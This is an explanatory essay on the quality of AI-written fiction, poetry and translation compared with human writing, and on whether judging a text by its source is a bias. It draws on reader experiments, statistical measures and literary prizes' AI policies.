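# Whether AI writing can be better than human writing, and whether judging a text by its source is a bias

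## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write stories, poems, essays and news articles. Critics, editors and researchers disagree about how good this writing is and whether readers should care that a machine produced it. People often confuse these two questions, and an invented example helps to separate them.

A reader finds a short story in an online magazine, admires it and gives it eight out of ten. Then she reads in a note at the foot of the page that a language model wrote it. She lowers her mark to five, although the story is the same.

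The eight may have been wrong, because she assumed that a person had chosen every detail for a reason, forgave the slack passages on that account, and looked harder only after reading the note. The five may have been wrong, because she marked the text down just for being labelled "AI". Or neither mark was wrong, because she first judged only the words on the page and later also judged how they were produced. In the same way, a spectator who admires a chess move and then learns that the player had a computer in his pocket can think less of the game and still admire the move just as much.

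The case raises two questions. The question of quality is whether text from a language model can equal or beat text by people. The question of bias is whether a reader who marks a text down on learning that a machine wrote it is making a mistake. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone could think that models write better short stories than most people do and still think the reader had good reason to lower her mark. It is also possible to think that models mostly write badly but that this reader, having read the story and judged it worth an eight, was wrong to take off three points.

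It is easy to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), a commentary in an Italian newspaper, starts from an experiment in which readers rated AI stories above human ones, and concludes that valuing a story for the life and labour behind it is "an aesthetic prejudice". The experiment is evidence about quality. The conclusion about bias needs a further premise, that a story's whole worth lies in what a reader can find in it without knowing where it came from, and people who value a story's origin deny that premise.

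*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports an experiment close to the invented case. Participants rated a text, then learned what share of it AI had supposedly generated or edited, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the text again. They also explained in writing why they had changed any rating. Their explanations may hint at which of the three stories about the reader is true, though people do not always report their own motives accurately.

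### How a language model writes

A language model is an AI system that produces text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It is first trained on a very large body of writing. At each point in that writing, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. To write, the system computes the probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce a different story each time.

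After this process, a model merely continues whatever text a user gives it, so developers train it further to follow requests. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from such later refinement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.

People who want a particular kind of writing from a finished model can get it in two main ways. Prompting means giving the model only instructions and examples, such as "write a story in the manner of this author" and perhaps a few sample passages. It leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the model further on chosen texts, such as one author's complete works. The model then tends to follow that author's habits even when the instructions do not describe them.

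Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested both prompting and fine-tuning. They asked graduates of creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, and prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do the same. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on everything the author had published. If an author wrote in another language, they used a single translator's versions so that the model would learn one English voice. Fine-tuning a model and generating text with it cost a median of $81 per author. Expert readers (those with professional or graduate training in writing) preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, and the fine-tuned passages to the human ones. "AI writing" in a headline may refer to either method, and a finding about one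 may be false of the other. A finding may also be out of date, since the makers of the models in this experiment have all replaced them.

### Who wrote it, and how much

A text's provenance is who or what produced it, and by what process. The magazine's note in the invented case gave the story's provenance. Labeling a text only "AI" leaves out most of the process. Nearly every writer uses a spelling checker, and some ask a model to tighten a paragraph or suggest a title. Others give a model their notes and get back a draft, which they may rewrite heavily or not at all. Some text is published without anyone having written it, revised it or perhaps even read it.

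Researchers have divided this range in different ways. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* sorts texts into five kinds: written by a person, lightly edited by AI, heavily edited by AI, generated by AI from a person's bullet points, and generated by AI from scratch. The study's human raters classified only 19% of the texts correctly, so these differences in how a text was produced are real but hard to see in the text itself.

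A single scale from "human" to "AI" combines things that can vary separately. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, use four scales instead. Replaceability is how far the writer could have produced the same text without AI. Effortfulness is how much work the writer put in, and intentionality is how deliberately the writer steered the model. Directness is how much of the model's output went straight into the final version. A writer might spend weeks steering a model through forty drafts of a story and then publish its sentences untouched, which scores high on effortfulness, intentionality and directness. People can reasonably disagree about whether she wrote the story, and asking how much AI she used will not capture that disagreement.

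The label "AI-assisted" can cover very different uses of AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists winners of Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, which admits work made with AI, and describes what is known of their methods. For the 2026 grand prize winner, *Genome Tower*, the disclosed use of AI was apparently limited to inventing the name of a fictional disease. For *Erinnerung*, which won a lesser award the same year, ChatGPT produced initial material, and the author, Rino Takinouchi, then corrected its pronouns and logic, changed the title and ending, and added scientific material. The organisers counted both as AI-assisted. A reader who lowers her mark on seeing that label can't tell from it which kind of use she is marking down.

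### Separating the text from the name

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without being told who wrote them, so that researchers can learn how good model-written text is apart from its reputation. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed each reader two passages written to the same brief, one by a person and one by a model, and made the reader choose the better one. They shuffled the left-right placement of the passages and the order of the pairs, so that a habit of favouring the left-hand text would not be mistaken for a preference about writing.

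Hiding a text's author is difficult because readers guess. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) kept any mention of AI out of their blind group's task. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses a less strict poetry experiment by Porter and Machery. One group of readers received no information about who wrote the poems, but the consent form had said that the study concerned perceptions of authorship in poetry, and after rating each poem these readers had to guess whether a person or an AI had written it. If readers wonder about this while reading a poem, their own guess can partly act as a label.

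A label experiment is the reverse of a blind comparison. Researchers show readers the same text under different stated authors, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers met AI-written stories that carried a human label, an AI label or none. Porter and Machery told one group that each poem was by a named poet and another that an AI program had written it. *Beauty Is Human* points out that the human label in that study brought a known name along with the claim of human authorship, so some of any drop in ratings under the AI label may come from losing a famous poet's name. This does not apply to the magazine's reader in the invented case, who had no famous name in mind.

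Neither design is enough to answer both questions. A blind comparison doesn't show how readers respond when they know the source, and a label experiment on AI stories alone doesn't show how human stories would have fared. A two-by-two design combines them by crossing the actual author with the stated author. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg used this design in *Bot or not*. Each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, so some of the labels were false.

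Suppose that four groups of readers rate stories out of ten in this way, and that their average ratings are the following invented numbers.

| Actual author | Stated author: a person | Stated author: an AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| A language model | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | |

The text effect is the difference in ratings that comes from the text being by a model and not a person. It is the difference between the rows, 6.5 − 5.5 = +1, so the model's stories rate one point higher. The label effect is the difference that comes from what readers are told about the author, with the text held constant. It is the difference between the columns, 5.5 − 6.5 = −1, so the AI label lowers ratings by one point. Because the effects have opposite signs, "readers prefer AI stories" and "readers mark down AI stories" are both accurate reports of this table. Sears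 and Weisberg found ratings with the same pattern of signs.

A magazine that labels everything truthfully would get only two of the four numbers from its readers, the 6 for human stories under a human label and the 6 for model stories under an AI label. Its editor would conclude that the source makes no difference, when two differences have cancelled out.

The averages can also hide how the label affects each kind of story. If the bottom right number were 4 instead of 6, the AI label would lower the scores of the model's stories by three points and those of the human stories by only one. The label effect would grow to −2. The text effect would be zero, since both rows would average 5.5, even though the model's stories would score a point higher than the human stories under a human label and a point lower under an AI label. Statisticians call it an interaction when the size of one effect depends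 on the other factor. When there is an interaction, the four separate numbers are more informative than either average.

The rows of such a table compare particular stories, so the text effect depends on which writers and which model the researchers picked. Its sign may flip if they compare a celebrated novelist's story with one from a hurried prompt. The label effect is a measured shift in ratings, which may or may not be a mistake by readers. Haverals and Martin call the shift they measured "attribution bias", and compute it as the difference between how often people chose the AI passage when the labels were swapped and how often they chose it when the labels were correct. This difference is a bias in the sense of a mistake only if a text's source gives readers no good reason to change their minds, and the four cells of the table can't show whether it does.

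### How things stand in late 2026

Current models write fluent prose, and many general readers (educated people without training in writing) cannot tell it from human work. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people judged news articles and could not reliably tell machine-written ones from human ones for any of the six models tested. Participants in *Bot or not* did no better than chance with short stories. The reader in the invented case would probably not have found out without the note.

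The people who run prizes disagree about what such a note should lead to. In October 2026 three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction in French that a person has written with AI. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) quotes their principle, "Only the work itself matters", which implies that judging a text by its source is a bias. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, objects that the prize sends the wrong message at a time when publishers are cutting ties with authors accused of using AI.

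Other prizes limit how much AI help writers may use. The Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, allows spelling and grammar tools in its 2027 competition but bars AI-generated text, even if a writer has edited or rewritten it, according to *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software. A story made the way Takinouchi made *Erinnerung* would be ineligible. In Canada, the Giller Prize and the Writers' Trust also exclude AI-written books. Both rely largely on publishers to check for them, according to Thompson's *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* (2026).

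Fang and colleagues note that only a small portion of platforms, publishers and other organisations have specified which uses of AI they accept and what writers must disclose. Among the 727 people they surveyed, those answering as readers were more likely to think disclosure necessary than those answering as writers.

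## What it means for one text to be better than another

A reader who gives a story eight out of ten may be rating how much she enjoyed it, how good its sentences were, or how much its plot surprised her. AI writing could be better than human writing in one of these respects and worse in another, so we need a standard before we can say which is better.

### Five standards

Pleasure and absorption concern whether a reader enjoys the text, loses track of time and wants to read on. Craft is the skill with which a text is made, as judged by people who know the form. It includes whether the dialogue sounds like speech and whether each scene serves a purpose. Many people race through thrillers they would admit are clumsily written.

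Truth and new information matter most in news, history and essays. A fluent article may still be false, and even an accurate one is useless to readers who already know what it says. A text is fit for its purpose if it does the job someone needs it to do. The leaflet in a box of tablets should be plain and hard to misread, so livelier prose would probably make it worse.

Originality is how far a text departs from other texts. Psychologists usually call a product creative only if it is both novel and appropriate to its task. A page of random letters is novel, but it isn't a creative story. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition of creativity for a collection of 78 creativity tests.

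Judging a text's originality requires comparing it with other texts. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible. GPT-4's average score was higher than people's. But "microscope" appeared in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. A single GPT-4 list can therefore look inventive to a reader who hasn't seen how often the same words appear in the others.

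Stories show a similar pattern. *StoryScope* (2026) uses 304 narrative features to compare stories written by a human author and five models for each of 10,272 prompts. The models' stories resemble one another closely, while the human authors make rarer choices on average. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* likewise contrasts single AI outputs, which may seem creative, with the sameness of AI output as a whole. An editor reading a pile of submissions would notice this resemblance immediately, but it makes no difference to someone who reads one AI story a year.

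The same text can therefore be better by one standard and worse by another. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes an experiment in which 68 business students rated film synopses of about 80 words, half written by people and half by a small fine-tuned language model. The model's synopses scored higher on most scales, but the human ones scored slightly higher for creativity. A distributor who wants a clear and attractive blurb has reason to pick the model's, while a studio looking for new ideas has a weaker reason to pick the human ones.

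Translations allow a closer comparison, because two translations of a novel share its plot and characters. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave avid readers the openings of 15 recent novels, about 8,000 words each, in both a published human translation and an AI translation. The readers rated each version on four scales. The human translations had about four times the odds of a higher rating on both smoothness and acceptability as a published book. They also rated higher on immersion and on the wish to read on, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

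After reading whole excerpts without interruption, the readers chose the human version in 19 of 30 cases (63%). They then compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words and chose the human one in 522 of 772 cases (68%). These shares are too close to support the conclusion that the human advantage is one of craft, which shows under close inspection and fades when people simply read. The whole-excerpt result looks weaker mainly because it rests on so few comparisons.

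### When readers weigh the standards differently

Experiments on AI fiction have produced conflicting results. In some, readers prefer it to human work, and in others critics reject it almost every time. Marco and colleagues propose that much of the conflict comes from the readers, who want different things from a story. They start from a model in which a reader's verdict on a text is a weighted sum of the text's features:

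U(text) = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

U, for utility, is how much the reader values the text. Each feature is a property of the text, such as readability, and its weight is how much this reader cares about it.

Suppose story A scores 9 out of 10 for readability and 4 for thematic depth, while story B scores 5 and 8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.8 and depth a weight of 0.2 values A at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 and B at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. A reader who reverses the weights values A at 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 and B at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4. The two readers reach different conclusions about which story is better, even though they agree on all four scores.

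Stories A and B tie at 6.5 when readability and depth have equal weight, so anyone who cares more about readability than depth prefers A. If 70 of the 100 people in an experiment do, A wins 70 to 30. If the researchers had recruited from a creative writing programme, B might have won with the same stories.

One text can be better than another whatever the reader's tastes. Story C scores 4 for readability and 3 for depth, lower than both A and B on each feature, so every reader who cares about either feature ranks it last.

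To see whether real readers differ in this way, Marco and colleagues pooled five earlier experiments, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story by computer, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, reading ease, spread of themes and swings of mood. For each reader, they trained a program to use the differences in features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped readers with similar profiles. The features all describe the words, and whether the way a work was made adds to its worth is a separate question.

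A program that had no information about the readers' professions sorted them into two groups. Judgments in the first group, which included most of the business students and paid online workers, depended mainly on sentence structure, vocabulary and reading ease. The second group, which included most of the critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and the emotional course of the story. Creative writing students were split between the two.

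On this account, AI stories do well where they have the features that the audience weights heavily. Marco and colleagues report how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the five experiments:

| Texts | Human writers | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film synopses | Ordinary writers, from public film databases | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories from one prompt | Writing students | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
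| Longer film synopses | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
| Short stories | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The table also shows a weakness in the explanation. The more expert readers were also judging work by more accomplished human writers, and the business students never compared a model's writing with *The New Yorker*'s. Differences between the writers could therefore produce much of the same pattern. The grouping of readers has a related problem, because people in the same experiment judged the same pool of stories, and a feature can affect their judgments only if it varies within that pool.

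The fifth experiment also used general readers, who scored the human stories higher on every criterion than AI stories from long-obsolete systems of the GPT-2 generation, so general readers do not favour machine text as such. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that readers differ, because their experts and general readers judged passages from the same contest. The experts preferred the human passages to the prompted AI passages, but the general readers thought the prompted ones better written.

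Marco and colleagues call the weighted sum a conceptual starting point, and their results suggest that it is too simple. A method that lets features affect one another predicted readers' choices better than one that only adds them up. A sum also lets any strength make up for any weakness. That may be roughly right for a story with a dull opening and a fine ending, but no amount of readability makes up for an invented quotation in a news report.

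### Better than whom, and in how many attempts

Whether AI writing can be better than human writing depends on which humans it is compared with. In the ten-word test, several leading models beat the average of 100,000 people. But the more creative half of those people, as a group, beat every model that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried, the newest from mid-2025. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports the same pattern on a different test of word association, where the leading models match the average person but the best person outscores the best model.

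Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models, some from as late as 2026, on three idea-generation tasks and two writing tasks (completing metaphors and composing short stories). The strongest models were competitive with people overall, but the top person still outscored the top model. Programs computed the scores from the novelty and diversity of the answers, so a strange story could score well even if it was dull.

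*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives very different results for tasks that involve associating, comparing and blending ideas. Its leaderboard, which includes models from 2026, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 55% of the maximum score and the human participants 36th with 14%. So the best people may be ahead of the models on one kind of creativity while ordinary participants are far behind on another. None of these tests measures whether a finished story is worth reading.

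*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) compared finished prose by models and trained writers, using a scoring program trained on professional writers' edits of AI drafts. When given a plot summary of about 30 words, the models wrote passages with median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10, against 8.9 for award-winning authors. When the instructions spelled out the content in detail, the newest models reached about 7.0, and creative writing students reached 8.6 from the same instructions. The gap is partly a result of the scoring method, because the researchers trained the program to give award-winning prose a 10 and published students' prose a 7.5. The models are also several generations old. These caveats don't explain as easily why detailed instructions improved the models' scores, which suggests that those models fell short partly because they lacked something to write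 about.

The number of attempts a model gets also matters. The models' scores in that comparison varied much more than the award-winning authors' did, and a writer with variable results gains most from being allowed to discard the bad ones. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tried this with passages of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A model produced 20 edited versions of each first draft, and the scoring program selected the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked that version against the first draft and a randomly chosen edit, without seeing the program's scores. The selected version had an average rank of 1.58 (1 being best), the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26.

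Suppose that one in 50 of a model's stories is good enough for a particular magazine. The chance that 100 requests produce at least one publishable story is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. For this magazine, it is true both that the model writes worse stories than the contributors and that it can write a story the magazine would print. If a person reads the hundred stories and chooses one, the result also depends on her judgment, so comparing it with the work of an unaided human writer doesn't test the model alone.

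### Whether a model can write a masterpiece in principle

One argument that AI writing can be better than human writing needs no experiment. A language model gives every possible next piece of text some probability above zero. A masterpiece is a finite sequence of these pieces, so its probability is the product of finitely many positive numbers, which is also above zero. If someone runs the model again and again, the chance that the masterpiece never appears shrinks towards zero. So a language model can write *Middlemarch*, or a better novel that nobody has written yet.

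The reasoning is sound, except that many systems choose only from the more probable pieces of text, which makes some texts impossible. A user who controls the settings can turn this restriction off. The argument proves that a model can produce any finite text.

But a monkey at a typewriter has the same power. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated what monkeys could type before the universe ends. They assumed a population of 200,000 chimpanzees typing for 10¹⁰⁰ years, with each one pressing one of 30 keys at random every second. A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its working life. It is possible in principle that all of them together would produce the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words, but the chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³, so nobody should expect it.

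A language model is far more likely than a chimpanzee at a typewriter to produce a given passage, because it has learned which pieces of text tend to follow which. But it still won't produce one particular unpublished text by chance. If a 300-word passage had 400 pieces and the model gave each one a probability of one in ten, its chance of producing the passage would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

This tiny probability is no evidence against models, because nobody needs that particular passage, and almost any 300 words that a model does write were about as improbable beforehand. The relevant probability is that of writing some good text, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as good. There are so many of these texts that the sum could be one in three even though each is extremely improbable, but it could also be one in a trillion. The in-principle argument shows only that the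 sum is greater than zero. To find out more, someone has to read what models write.

There is some reason to expect language models to give good texts disproportionately low probability. Models lean towards likely continuations. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that a program trained on expert preferences rated continuations higher in quality when they depended less on the words just before them. A predictable continuation may be the cliché that the opening suggests.

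Adding randomness to AI writing can improve it in some ways and worsen it in others. Developers add randomness by raising a setting called temperature, which makes the system pick improbable words or parts of words more often. In *LLM Review* (2026), a higher temperature raised stories' scores for ideas and world-building but noticeably lowered their scores for logic. Scores for depth of character rose at first and then fell as temperature increased.

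Someone also has to recognise the good text. If the magazine again gets two good stories in every hundred, and its editor accepts 90% of the good stories but also, by mistake, 10% of the others, she accepts on average 1.8 good stories and 9.8 bad ones from each hundred. Fewer than one in six of her picks is good, even though she judges nine stories in ten correctly, because good stories are so rare.

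Handing the reading to another model isn't safe either. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu collected 4,729 judgments of which of two texts was better written, most of them by experts, and checked how often models agreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, and its o3, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, agreed 64% of the time. One model preferred a machine-written paragraph to a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. A scoring program that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained for the task agreed with the judgments 74% of the time.

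In 2026, every automatic judge that Ferstler and colleagues tried still favoured the AI translations, while their readers favoured the human ones. The phrases readers highlighted also showed that the AI translations varied more in quality within a single book, so anyone choosing AI text would have to check all of it. Automatic judges may improve, since Beaty and colleagues trained one that matches people's creativity ratings about as well as a leading model does but favours AI text much less.

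### What disagreement does to the word "better"

Talk of good texts assumes that people can agree on which texts are good. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, expert readers agreed moderately about which passages were better written, while the kappa for general readers was close to 0.

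Agreement may be low because some readers are careless or undecided and would give a different answer tomorrow, or because the two texts are nearly equal. Readers may also judge carefully and consistently but weigh qualities differently, like the two readers of stories A and B. Only this last cause suggests that quality is personal. A researcher can partly separate the causes by showing people the same pair twice, since readers with settled tastes will repeat their choice and careless ones often won't.

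Some disagreement about which text is better comes from near-ties. In the editing experiment, a professional writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less on the program's ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. If verdicts were purely private taste, the size of the gap would make no difference. The program had learned from trained writers, and the judges were trained writers too, so the pattern is evidence of a standard shared within a profession, but it does not show that everyone else should adopt it.

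People who think quality is objective hold that a story has its merits whether or not anyone notices them. They can say that general readers disagree because they lack the training to see those merits. If quality is whatever a community of readers agrees on, then "better" has a clear meaning among critics and perhaps none among readers in general. Marco and colleagues lean towards a more personal view. They treat differences between readers as meaningful and suspect that a universal standard of good writing is too simple.

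Expert agreement alone can't decide between these views. Critics might agree because they see the same merits or because they took the same kind of course. The automatic judges of the translations were unanimous, but few people would take that as proof that the AI versions were better. It would help to know whether experts can point out features that change a general reader's mind once she notices them. If they can, she missed something when she first judged the text, and this could be true even on the personal view. The magazine's reader might take back her score of eight after finding a loosely written passage she had skimmed, even though she still wants the same things from a story.

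An average preference can also be reliable when individual readers disagree. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer text A to text B. Two readers picked at random will agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Yet in a sample of a thousand readers, about 600 will prefer A, and A will win again in a repeat of the experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers behaved much like this. As a group they clearly favoured the prompted AI passages, but they hardly agreed with one another. "Better" here means "preferred by more of these readers". That is useful to a publisher who sells to thousands, but much less useful to someone choosing a story for herself, who would do better to ask a friend whose verdicts have usually matched her own.

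## Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

When general readers don't know who wrote what, they often like AI text at least as much as human text. Readers with training in writing usually prefer the human text. In one large exception, they preferred a model's imitations of a celebrated author to those by trained writers after researchers fine-tuned the model on the author's books. How much these results mean depends on who the human writers were and how much help the model got from its instructions.

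### Poems and short stories

The best-known early result comes from Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry study. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write poems in the style of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. In the first of two experiments, 1,634 people each read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, because they judged the imitations to be human more often than the real poems. In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and gave the AI poems higher ratings.

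Porter and Machery think that simplicity explains both results. The imitations were easy to understand on a first reading, so people without much experience of poetry enjoyed them. When these readers found a real poem hard to understand, they mistook its difficulty for the incoherence they expected from a machine.

This explains the wrong guesses well, but it does not make the ratings wrong, because a reader who gets nothing from a difficult poem can truthfully say she enjoyed the easy one more. Some of the difficulty probably came from old words, since six centuries separate Chaucer from Lasky. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a model far behind today's could already please casual readers of poetry.

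A test of stories using the same generation of model was less favorable to AI. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 German students a topic each, such as "a creative saleswoman", and 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. In September 2023 they gave ChatGPT the same 100 topics. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories without knowing its source.

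The two sets did equally well on novelty and entertainment, but readers of the AI stories were less "transported" (absorbed in the story, picturing its world and feeling with its characters). Appel and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns such as "she" and "I", which help a reader take up a character's point of view. They did not test this by adding or removing pronouns, so the pronouns may only be a sign of something else, such as fewer scenes between people. The experiment used many stories, so no single bad one could decide the result. But undergraduates wrote the human stories for course credit, so roughly matching them is a modest achievement.

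In January 2025, for *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) invited 20 volunteers to the public library of Mortara, a small town in northern Italy. They read three complete stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words and scored each from 0 to 10. One was by the famous author Alberto Moravia, from his *Roman Tales* of 1954. GPT-4o wrote the other two from prompts designed to copy the plot and style of Moravia's story. Two readers did not score all three stories, which left 18.

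The AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42, and Moravia's averaged 6.83. Individual scores typically differed from these averages by about two points, so with 18 readers a gap of half a point could easily be chance. When guessing who wrote the stories, readers connected the AI stories with Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, and one connected Moravia's with an English novelist who, from the description, must be Nick Hornby. In Farrell's earlier experiments with the same texts, translators and translation students had noticed grammatical errors and traces of English in the AI stories, but none of the library readers mentioned them.

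The library readers may not have been entirely blind, since some knew Farrell and at least two knew that he studied AI text. The comparison also used a single story to represent Moravia, and several readers found it slow.

### Imitating celebrated authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a much larger contest, described earlier, in which AI models and graduates of writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors. The details of its design affect what it proves.

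With the help of five doctoral students of English literature, the researchers chose a published passage by each author and put together a brief for it. The brief contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in the chosen passage. For each author, three writers each wrote a passage from the brief, for $75 and with no time limit, producing 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same brief. The researchers then paired each human passage with one AI passage.

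To fine-tune the models, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happens in each piece. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words. They left out of the training the passage by each author that the human writers had imitated. Each of the 30 models then wrote one version of that passage from a description, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human versions, which made 90 pairs.

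Three expert readers and about 20 general readers judged every pair. The experts were the 28 people who had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own work. For quality, readers chose the better written of the two passages. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the version closer to it in style and voice. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers dropped people who rushed or who had a model write their explanations. This left 10,920 judgments.

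### Odds ratios and win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues give their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A win rate is the share of judgments in which readers chose the AI passage, and the odds are that share divided by the remaining share. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72.

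The odds ratio in this experiment is the first of these numbers divided by the second, 1.38 / 0.72, or about 1.9. The reported figure for experts judging the quality of fine-tuned text is 1.87, and the small difference comes from rounding the win rate. Because the human passage's odds are just the AI passage's odds turned upside down, dividing one by the other squares the odds:

odds ratio = (win rate / (1 − win rate))²

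When general readers compared the quality of fine-tuned AI text and human text, they chose the AI passage 70% of the time, or 2.3 times as often as the human one. The odds ratio for this result was 5.42, where 1 means no preference, but that does not mean they chose the AI passage more than five times as often.

The table gives both measures. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the win rates for fine-tuned text. The win rates for prompted text are calculated from the odds ratios using the formula, and are approximate because they average over three models.

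| AI passages | Readers | Better written: odds ratio | Better written: AI win rate | Closer in style: odds ratio | Closer in style: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.16 | about 29% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | about 57% | 1.06 | about 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

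The paper describes the experts as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted AI text. They chose the human passage roughly three times in four, which is still a strong preference.

The largest shift in the table is in style. Both groups of readers thought a model trained on all of an author's books sounded much more like that author than a graduate writer did. The shift in quality is also large, but the experts' final preference for the AI is fairly slight. The margin of error on their odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or win rates of about 52% to 63%.

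### What the readers agreed about

Experts usually agreed on which passage in a pair was better, so the 58% win rate does not reflect random choices between passages they could hardly tell apart in quality. The kappa among experts judging the quality of fine-tuned text was 0.67, compared with 0.41 for prompted text. With a win rate of 58%, a kappa of 0.67 means that two experts looking at the same pair made the same choice about 84% of the time. This suggests that experts clearly preferred the fine-tuned text in some pairs and the human text in others.

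General readers agreed hardly more after fine-tuning than before it. Their kappa for quality was 0.08 with prompted text and 0.12 with fine-tuned text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had a quality win rate above one half for 28 of the 30 authors, and that its lead was statistically significant for 21. The results pool all readers, and about seven in eight judgments came from general readers, so these figures are weak evidence of how many authors the experts thought the model had imitated well. The number of books an author had written made no visible difference.

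There were also only 30 fine-tuned passages, one for each author. The margins of error in the main analysis account for similarities among each reader's judgments, but not for each AI passage appearing in three pairs, so one lucky passage counts three times. Another run of the same models might have moved the experts' 58% a few points either way, and a drop of a few points would have made it a tie.

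### Whom the models beat

The paper's title says that readers prefer the AI's output to that of expert human writers. The experts were skilled writers in their twenties and thirties from leading American writing programmes, and several have since won fellowships or signed with major publishers. But they were writing a short passage in somebody else's voice, which many writers practise as an exercise and few become known for.

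In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) didn't ask readers to choose between the AI's version and the original author's own, because readers could have found the original with a web search, or might have known it already and favoured it for that reason. This was a sensible precaution, but it limits what the experiment can show. The results show that a model trained on Marilynne Robinson's novels imitates her better than most young writers do, but not whether it writes as well as she does.

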